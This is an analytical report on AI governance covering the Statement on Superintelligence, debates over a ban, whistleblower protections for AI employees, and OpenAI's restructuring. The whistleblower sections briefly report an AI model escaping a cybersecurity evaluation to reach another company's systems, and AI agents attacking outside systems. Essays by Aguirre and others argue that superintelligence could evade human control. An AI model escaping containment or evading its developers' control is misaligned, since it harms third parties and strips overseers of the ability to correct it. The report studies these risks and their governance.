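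The Future of Life Institute also published two definitions of superintelligence. In the statement's preamble, it is AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but in the press release it only has to outperform them at "most". A system that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but remained poor at persuasion might meet only the second definition. Nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks, and a regulator could not test a system against either definition until somebody had built it.

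"Not lifted before" sets minimum conditions for ending the ban. Even if both were met, the sentence would not oblige a government to end it, so someone who wants a permanent prohibition can sign without conceding anything. *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, the campaign's page of ready-made posts for supporters, is looser. It calls for a ban on superintelligence "until it can be made safe and controllable", which suggests that the ban would end once a method existed. The statement itself requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Scientists might agree that a safe method existed and still expect a hurried company to skip it. For the condition to be met, they would have to trust the developers and regulators as well as the technique, so the condition fits both the competence diagnosis and the present-methods diagnosis.

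The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify who would measure the "broad scientific consensus", which disciplines would count, how many scientists could dissent, or whether scientists at AI companies would be included. Tegmark wants scientists without a conflict of interest to judge whether products are safe, but that would exclude many of the people who know the leading systems best.

The scientists would also have to agree on how safe a superintelligence must be. Yoshua Bengio, who signed, wants systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Zvi asks only for a risk "far lower than it is now", and doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. The word "controllably" adds a separate requirement. A benevolent machine that ignored its makers' orders might be safe, but nobody could control it, so the ban would continue.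 The signatories don't specify who must have control, so a machine that perfectly obeyed one company would also count as controllable.

"Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all of them. A commenter on Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. People often come to accept a technology that once frightened them, but usually by living with it, which they could not do if nobody was allowed to build it.

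### A ban or a safety standard?

Signatories and publications described the statement's demand differently. Stuart Russell, who signed, said that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. Mary-Anne Williams of UNSW Sydney, who also signed, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban", not a temporary pause, in an article for The Conversation that Asia Times republished. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium, while The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported a call for a pause.

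Williams's reading is closer to the statement's wording, since the signatories ask for a prohibition that would start before anyone had met a safety standard and would have no end date. Russell is right that a developer could eventually satisfy the first condition, but he leaves out the second, public buy-in, which is not a safety measure.

The two also seem to disagree more about what to demand than about the danger. Williams fears a system that takes its instructions too literally, such as one that tries to end climate change by eliminating humans because they emit greenhouse gases. That is a failure of alignment, and she doesn't claim it is impossible to prevent. She objects to superintelligent agents that operate beyond human control "without aligning with human well-being".

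### Why people signed

Bengio expects AI to surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. He wants scientists to work out how to design harmless systems so that people can "safely advance toward superintelligence", a demand that follows from the present-methods diagnosis. He also wants the public to have a much stronger say, which no technical result would provide.

The actor Stephen Fry comes nearer to the impossibility diagnosis, saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the ban he endorsed would be permanent.

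For several signatories, alignment was at most part of the problem. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, complained that nobody knows how to control smarter-than-human machines, but he also called creating them "immoral" and "completely unnecessary", objections that better control would not answer. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, thought the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity", and asked for AI that serves dignity and justice. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt worried about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. His complaint was about what companies do with their products, including those that already work as intended.

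The signatories were also an unusual political mix. Castanet reported that the organisers had recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to President Trump's movement. The two men signed alongside Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Tegmark blamed the market. He had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign, because he thought they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going" and not be overtaken, and he said he empathised with them. His colleague Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was harsher and complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed.

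### *Keep the Future Human*

Aguirre had made a fuller case that March in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argued that governments should close the "gates" to AGI as well as to superintelligence. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A superhuman chess program falls short because it is narrow, and a general chatbot may fall short because it needs constant human supervision. Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI", his term for powerful systems that lack the full combination. He expects these systems to transform medicine, science and education while people remain in charge.

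He proposes four measures:

- Developers would account for all the computation they use to train and run models.
- Governments would impose hard caps on both, so that AI could become neither too powerful nor too fast. Security features built into chips, like those in modern phones, could help enforce the caps.
- Anyone who built a system combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning that they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken care. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt.
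- The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development as well as before release.

Aguirre's explanation of the danger is close to the impossibility diagnosis. He calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable" and asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. Yampolskiy makes the same argument, and Aguirre's version has the same weaknesses.

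But Aguirre is writing about the type of AI that companies are pursuing now. He thinks humanity might one day choose to build more "sovereign" systems, once it has the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely. He hopes these would be less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors". He therefore seems to believe that people could never control a superintelligence but might eventually build one they could trust without controlling it. This view combines an impossibility diagnosis about control with a present-methods diagnosis about alignment.

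It also fits awkwardly with the statement his institute published seven months later. If nobody could overrule the benefactor, it would fail the controllability requirement, and the prohibition would have to stay in place.

Much of Aguirre's case would still hold if alignment were completely solved. He expects obedient AGI to concentrate power in a few giant companies, replace most people who do cognitive work, and make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. He also thinks it could lead to war, because a major power would act if a rival were building something that promised a decisive advantage.

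### Could anyone turn it into law?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the prohibition would be either unworkable or dangerous. He debated Tegmark in November 2025 in Shapira's podcast episode *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued that a ban would need a statute, and that any statutory definition of superintelligence would also forbid systems that people want. He imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, compressed a century of scientific progress into a decade, and was better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it need not pose the risks that worried Tegmark. He suspected that legislators would end up banning the model two versions after the current one.

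Ball also objected to the conditions for lifting the ban. He said researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it, so somebody would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in confinement. If only one approved group could do that, he argued, it would have a monopoly and might become "a global governmental cartel".

This explains Ball's remark in the online argument over the statement, which Zvi reproduces. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, because his concern was the "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, had assumed that the drafters added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. A permanent ban would still need enforcement, but it would not need a system for licensing people to build superintelligence.

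MIRI's draft treaty would let the United States and China decide between themselves when the halt ends, which lends some support to Ball's concern about concentrated power. The treaty limits training compute, so it needs no legal test of superintelligence, but the limits would cover many systems that are nowhere near superintelligent, which was Ball's other complaint.

Supporters replied that a demand can come before a plan. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people should first establish that they care about something and then work out specific policies, and asked why even Ball's version of the ban would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He was right, because an inspector can see a child in a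 factory, but nobody can recognise a future superintelligence from outside a data centre. Tegmark's comparison justifies making the demand before there is a plan, but it doesn't show how to draft the law.

In the debate, Tegmark said the law wouldn't have to define superintelligence. Companies would have to persuade an agency like the one that approves medicines that a system would not, for example, help terrorists make bioweapons or overthrow the government. Independent experts would then weigh the system's harms against its benefits. Ball remarked that this was a licensing regime instead of a ban, and Tegmark replied that it was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech". His answer supports Russell's reading of the statement, but it leaves out much of what the signatories asked for, because a panel of experts could license a system that most scientists distrusted and most voters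 opposed.

Ball had doubts about licensing too. Aviation regulators, he said, check that a manufacturer's parts and procedures meet known standards, rather than asking it to prove that a plane will never crash. He could not see what the equivalent would be for a technology that does almost everything. He also expected industries that felt threatened by AI to misuse a powerful regulator, perhaps by getting it to reject any model that might eliminate jobs. Tegmark's counterexample was nuclear power, where a builder must show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. But researchers cannot yet make that kind of calculation for AI, so the same rule would for now act as a ban.

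Ball preferred to make developers liable for harm caused by reckless conduct or gross negligence. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with extinction, or with any disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) agreed that lawmakers would struggle to define the threshold, and warned that a prohibition could drive the work underground or offshore. He granted that a prohibition offers "moral clarity", and noted that red lines already exist for human cloning and for biological and chemical weapons. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicted that a Western ban would give China a monopoly. That is a good objection to a ban that covers only the West. The signatories didn't propose limiting the ban in this way, but they also didn't explain how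 to persuade China to accept one.

### Signatures and what followed

According to The Nation Thailand, more than 800 people had signed the statement when the Future of Life Institute released it. The total passed 15,000 the same day and had reached almost 65,000 by the institute's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The signatories included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

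Growth in signatures then slowed sharply. Chesterman puts the total at about 68,000 in late 2025, and the statement's website showed 71,390 on 26 July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main website showed 134,015 in June 2026, without explaining the difference. The figure of 71,390 is safer to use because the statement's website partly shows how the organisers reached it.

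In March 2026 the institute helped to organise *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters included ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. It contains 34 principles, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The declaration repeats the two conditions for superintelligence, as The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reported, and also calls for off-switches, labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause serious harm. Most of the principles would regulate an industry that kept building AI. They allow people who disagree about superintelligence, or rarely think about it, to campaign together against the companies.

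In September 2026 Miotti cited the statement as evidence of growing political momentum for an international ban, along with Sobel's bill in Britain and a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced in America. He also credited public alarm over that summer's AI incidents for this momentum, so it is hard to tell how much the statement contributed.

By then the institute was also asking for more immediate steps. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls that month for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Four days later, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. The demand in his title is much narrower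 than a prohibition on superintelligence, but companies could start complying before anyone defines superintelligence.

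## The right to warn and whistleblower protection

Some employees of AI companies have asked for the freedom to tell outsiders what they know, which is a much smaller demand than a ban on superintelligence. Their campaign grew out of a dispute at OpenAI in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox described the agreement the company gave to departing staff. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, she wrote that it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

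Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then published documents signed by Altman that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, though his signature doesn't prove that he knew how his staff were using that power.

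On 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Fallout*, pointed out that OpenAI had not claimed to have released everyone, and that people still under the agreement couldn't say so.

One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

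### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published an open letter. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

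1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
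4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try that first.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not protect them because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". Unlike an engineer who sees her employer dumping toxic waste, a researcher who thought in 2024 that her employer was training a dangerous model usually had no crime to report, because hardly any laws set safety standards for models.

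The call for a right to warn rests on a competence diagnosis. Although the signatories listed loss of control and human extinction among the risks, they were hopeful that the risks could be adequately reduced with help from scientists, policymakers and the public. They blamed the companies, which knew far more than anyone else about their systems and had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Telling outsiders the facts helps only if some of them can judge the danger and make the developer change course.

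In 2024 that assumption was weak. The signatories complained that there was no effective government oversight, so a regulator who received a warning might have had no power to act on it. They addressed their demand to the companies, which they did not trust to share information voluntarily. They also doubted that special corporate structures would help, and former employees later joined the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring.

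People could sign the letter without believing that better-informed outsiders would be enough. Kokotajlo, who signed it, later signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition.

### From promises to law

Legislators in California, Washington and Brussels have since taken up parts of the demand. They differ most on whether an employee may report a danger when nobody has broken a rule.

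| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees can report only violations of law | Current and former employees and contractors | People with a work connection to the company, including contractors, shareholders and managers |
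| What | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | State Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with power to act | The employer, public authorities including the EU's AI Office, and in limited cases the public |
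| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, court orders and lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation | National law provides compensation and penalties |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Pending in Congress | In force for AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly governs what developers must publish and report. Its whistleblower rules define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

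SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee need only show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then produce "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that state fines for retaliation are capped at $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's stricter duties. The threat of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

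Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI expects most employees who work on safety to be covered, but thinks courts may have to decide. The law excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Congress has been slower. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that May. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office announced that 22 groups backed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous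 consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still proposing additions to the final defence bill at the end of that month.

Another federal proposal could weaken California's rules. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models. Its authors later split it up. One sponsor's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the package would replace California's frontier safety law with federal rules. Lau and colleagues report that by November that sponsor, Representative Lori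 Trahan, was rewriting the main safety bill to override only weaker state laws.

The European Union already had a general whistleblower law, the 2019 Directive, which member states carry out through national legislation. If an employee shows that she made a report and was then treated badly, her employer has to prove that it had other, justified reasons for the treatment. The Directive also protects people who go public in certain circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act.

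In November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel for confidential or anonymous reports to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes who may use it. According to the journal eucrim, the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to report what it has done within three months. People who used the channel in its first eight months had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically cover AI Act reports until August 2026.

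### An unsafe model and no broken rule

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests a new model and concludes that it could break out of its test environment and attack other companies' computers. Her managers listen, disagree and carry on. They have followed their published safety procedures and misled nobody, so as far as she can tell they have broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine much the same situation at OpenAI before July 2026, when one of its models did escape from a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

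California's older whistleblower law would not protect her, because it covers only violations of law. SB 53 probably would if she works on safety, but probably wouldn't if she is a contractor or an engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents.

She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the harm could be catastrophic. A model that evades its developer's control poses a kind of danger the law covers, but an attack on one company might do far less than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

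Under SB 53, an employee who meets both conditions can report her concerns to the Attorney General and sue if her employer fires her. The company might still go ahead with the model unchanged. The Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when a company has not broken the law, so SB 53 could protect her job without making anyone safer.

The U.S. Senate bill, which would protect no one until Congress passes it, would not limit protection to certain jobs or require a minimum number of casualties. An employee whose managers listened to her concern but disagreed could take it to a member of Congress. If she lost her job for doing so, she could claim reinstatement and twice her lost pay. She would need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Because her managers did respond, a court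 might have to decide whether her objection to their decision was reasonable.

The Directive would protect a colleague in the company's Paris office only if he suspected a breach of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so he could probably report a breach if he reasonably believed that the company had left a serious risk unaddressed. He would not be protected if he accepted that the company had done everything the Act requires.

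His report would go to an office that can act on it, since the European Commission began enforcing these rules in August, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The researcher in San Francisco could probably use the same channel, but she might struggle to use a European law to protect herself from retaliation by her American employer.

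### Secrets, false alarms and internal channels

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, since details of a model's weaknesses could help a rival or an attacker. Hilton and colleagues accepted this and asked employees not to release confidential information unnecessarily. But they also wanted employees to be free to go to the public when no adequate process for reporting concerns existed, which would often leave employees to judge whether their own company's process was adequate.

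American legislators chose a narrower rule. Both SB 53 and the Senate bill protect reports to officials, but not to newspapers. California also exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. These limits answer most of the objection about secrecy, but they leave out the public, to whom the signatories wanted companies to be accountable. The dispute at OpenAI started because the company made departing staff promise never to criticise it publicly. Neither text would by itself stop this practice, as long as staff could still go to the authorities.

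Employees can also be wrong, and tests of AI models are often hard to interpret. A mistaken report to an official may lead only to an unnecessary investigation, while a mistaken story in the press could damage an innocent company. SB 53's high threshold should reduce false alarms, but the Institute for Law & AI worries that it will also deter people with real concerns, because nobody can calculate precisely how much harm a new model might do. If the danger is extinction, it makes sense to tolerate many false alarms. But officials must be able to recognise the real warning among them, and the institute says California's agencies still need access to the expertise to do so.

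Companies may reply that employees should raise concerns internally first, because the company knows the technology and can fix a problem fastest. The Decoder reported that when the 2024 letter appeared, OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee that included Altman. An employee who objected to one of Altman's decisions might not have trusted that committee.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and inform directors every quarter, except any director the report accuses. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could probably still identify who made a report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

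An internal channel also can't help if managers hear the warning and reject it. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this account from a letter by 20 Democratic members of Congress, who took it from The New York Times. If it is accurate, the warning reached people who could have acted on it, but they put the schedule first.

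### What has happened to people who spoke up

There is little public evidence of how employees have used the new laws. California's Attorney General does not have to start publishing yearly, anonymised summaries of employees' reports until January 2027. The best-known cases involve people who spoke to their managers, to outside researchers or to the public.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Rules like California's, which make the company justify the dismissal, would help most here, but only if the law protects the kind of warning the employee gave.

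In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a company spokesperson as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information". The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

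Nobody has publicly established what they told Greenblatt, so it is too early to call them whistleblowers. But even if they had warned him of a grave danger, neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill would have covered that conversation, because neither lists independent researchers among the people an employee may tell. The 2024 letter did include them, calling for employees to be able to take their concerns to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", as well as to the board and to regulators.

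A public warning can get politicians' attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused his employer and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Lawmakers from both parties called for new rules that week, including some who had rarely spoken about AI, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). It is harder to show that he changed policy, because the House bill on safety audits that the article mentions dated from July, and several AI agents had already attacked outside systems that summer. His warning was also mostly a judgement about the race rather than a secret he had uncovered.

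### Disclosure when control is impossible

A person who thinks nobody can ever control a superintelligence has good reasons to support whistleblowers. Accounts from inside the companies could persuade voters and governments to accept a ban. Under a ban, inspectors would need informers to help find hidden training runs, as MIRI's draft treaty recognises. Representative Greg Casar, who led the October letter to OpenAI, also sponsors a bill to ban superintelligence. In the letter, he and his colleagues asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight.

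Disclosure can correct a developer's conduct only if there is a safe way to build AI. Under the impossibility diagnosis, a company could publish every test result, listen to every critic and follow every regulator's advice, and still be building something nobody could control.

For an employee who believes superintelligence can't be controlled, the most important fact to report is that OpenAI wants to build AGI. OpenAI has long said this openly, so her report would tell the authorities nothing new. She would also have trouble showing that an objection to every possible superintelligence identifies the "specific" danger that both SB 53 and the Senate bill require. Under the Senate bill, she could argue that stopping development was the only appropriate response, but she would first have to convince a court that it was reasonable to believe control was impossible.

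## The fight over OpenAI's corporate structure

In April 2025 ten former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, asked two state governments to keep the company under a charity's control. Three Nobel laureates, Stuart Russell and several law professors also signed their open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). Unlike the right-to-warn letter, which was about what outsiders could learn from AI companies, it was about who should control OpenAI.

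### A charity in charge of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. In an email that May, Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. If AGI cannot be stopped, who builds it is one of the few things people can still influence.

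Donors gave $130.5 million, but OpenAI decided that it would need billions for computing power. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money under four restrictions:

1. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The directors' legal duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", even if the company never made a profit.
2. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, at first 100 times the investment. Anything above it belonged to the nonprofit.
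3. Most directors had to be independent, which meant holding no equity in OpenAI.
4. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would govern it. Microsoft, the main investor, had no right to AGI under its contract.

OpenAI had also published a charter promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The promise was meant to avoid a late-stage race that left no time for safety precautions.

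State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could enforce the nonprofit's duties. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit pursued charitable projects in health care, education and science. Only shareholders could sue the directors for striking the wrong balance.

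OpenAI argued that its rivals could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, and that some investors could demand their money back if the company did not simplify its finances. In a later letter quoted by Lawfare, Altman wrote that in 2015 the founders "did not really know how AGI was going to get built, or used".

### November 2023

The nonprofit's directors had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and in November 2023 they used it to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. The episode started the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

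The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, but they also needed the staff to stay. The episode shows that a board can have full legal control of a company and lose control in practice within a week if the employees prefer the chief executive. It was an imperfect test of the nonprofit's power over safety, since the directors did not accuse Altman of releasing a particular dangerous system.

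### Four attempts to stop the conversion

Not for Private Gain, a letter to Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, asked them to block OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control and to make the company explain how the plan would serve its mission. The letter called for keeping the profit caps, the promise to stop and assist, and the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI. It also called for a board with enough expertise, staff and money to stand up to management.

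OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history. The signatories answered that no amount of money could make up for the loss of control. They compared the plan to a charity for nuclear safety selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. This is a good argument about the charity's purpose, but it depends on control being worth something in practice, which the events of 2023 had put in doubt.

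The former employees had different fears. Nisan Stiennon said OpenAI "may one day build technology that could get us all killed", NBC DFW reported. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, was concerned about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created", according to Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. Hedley's concern would remain even if AGI obeyed its owners perfectly.

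A few days earlier, some former employees, twelve by AgileAIDev's count, had asked the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept a brief supporting his opposition to the company's motions to dismiss. They wanted the court to let his claims go ahead, which was a narrower request than the letter's signatories made.

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection of reporting and documents about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. They asked the public and OpenAI, rather than a court, for higher standards of governance and leadership. Not for Private Gain later cited the collection's material on conflicts of interest when it questioned whether some of OpenAI's "independent" directors really were independent.

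Musk's demands went furthest. He wanted the court to undo the reorganisation, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused the two men of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because Musk also owns xAI, a rival developer that stood to gain if he won, his lawsuit is weak evidence of what he thinks makes AI dangerous.

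### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI gave up part of its plan long before Musk's case came to trial. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would still control the business after the business became a public benefit corporation (OpenAI, 2025). In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) said this "might be a step in the right direction" but asked for details.

The company completed its restructuring on 28 October, after the two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it. In return they obtained 20 concessions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the first proposal:

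| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appointment of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
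| Promise to stop and assist | In the charter | Not mentioned | In the charter, which the company adopts |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2 per cent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, and no profits above a cap | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit's board can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings. OpenAI must also publish yearly reports on its progress towards the mission, and give California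 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to any material reduction in its own rights.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Not for Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. It pointed out that, with one exception, the same people sat on the nonprofit's board and the company's. If those directors cared mainly about the company, the nonprofit's right to choose the company's board would mean little. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

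The nonprofit's right to extra shares creates another conflict of interest. It takes effect only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake is worth $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI, so the nonprofit would receive the extra shares only if OpenAI were worth roughly $5 trillion. The organisers worried that this would bias the safety committee towards speed.

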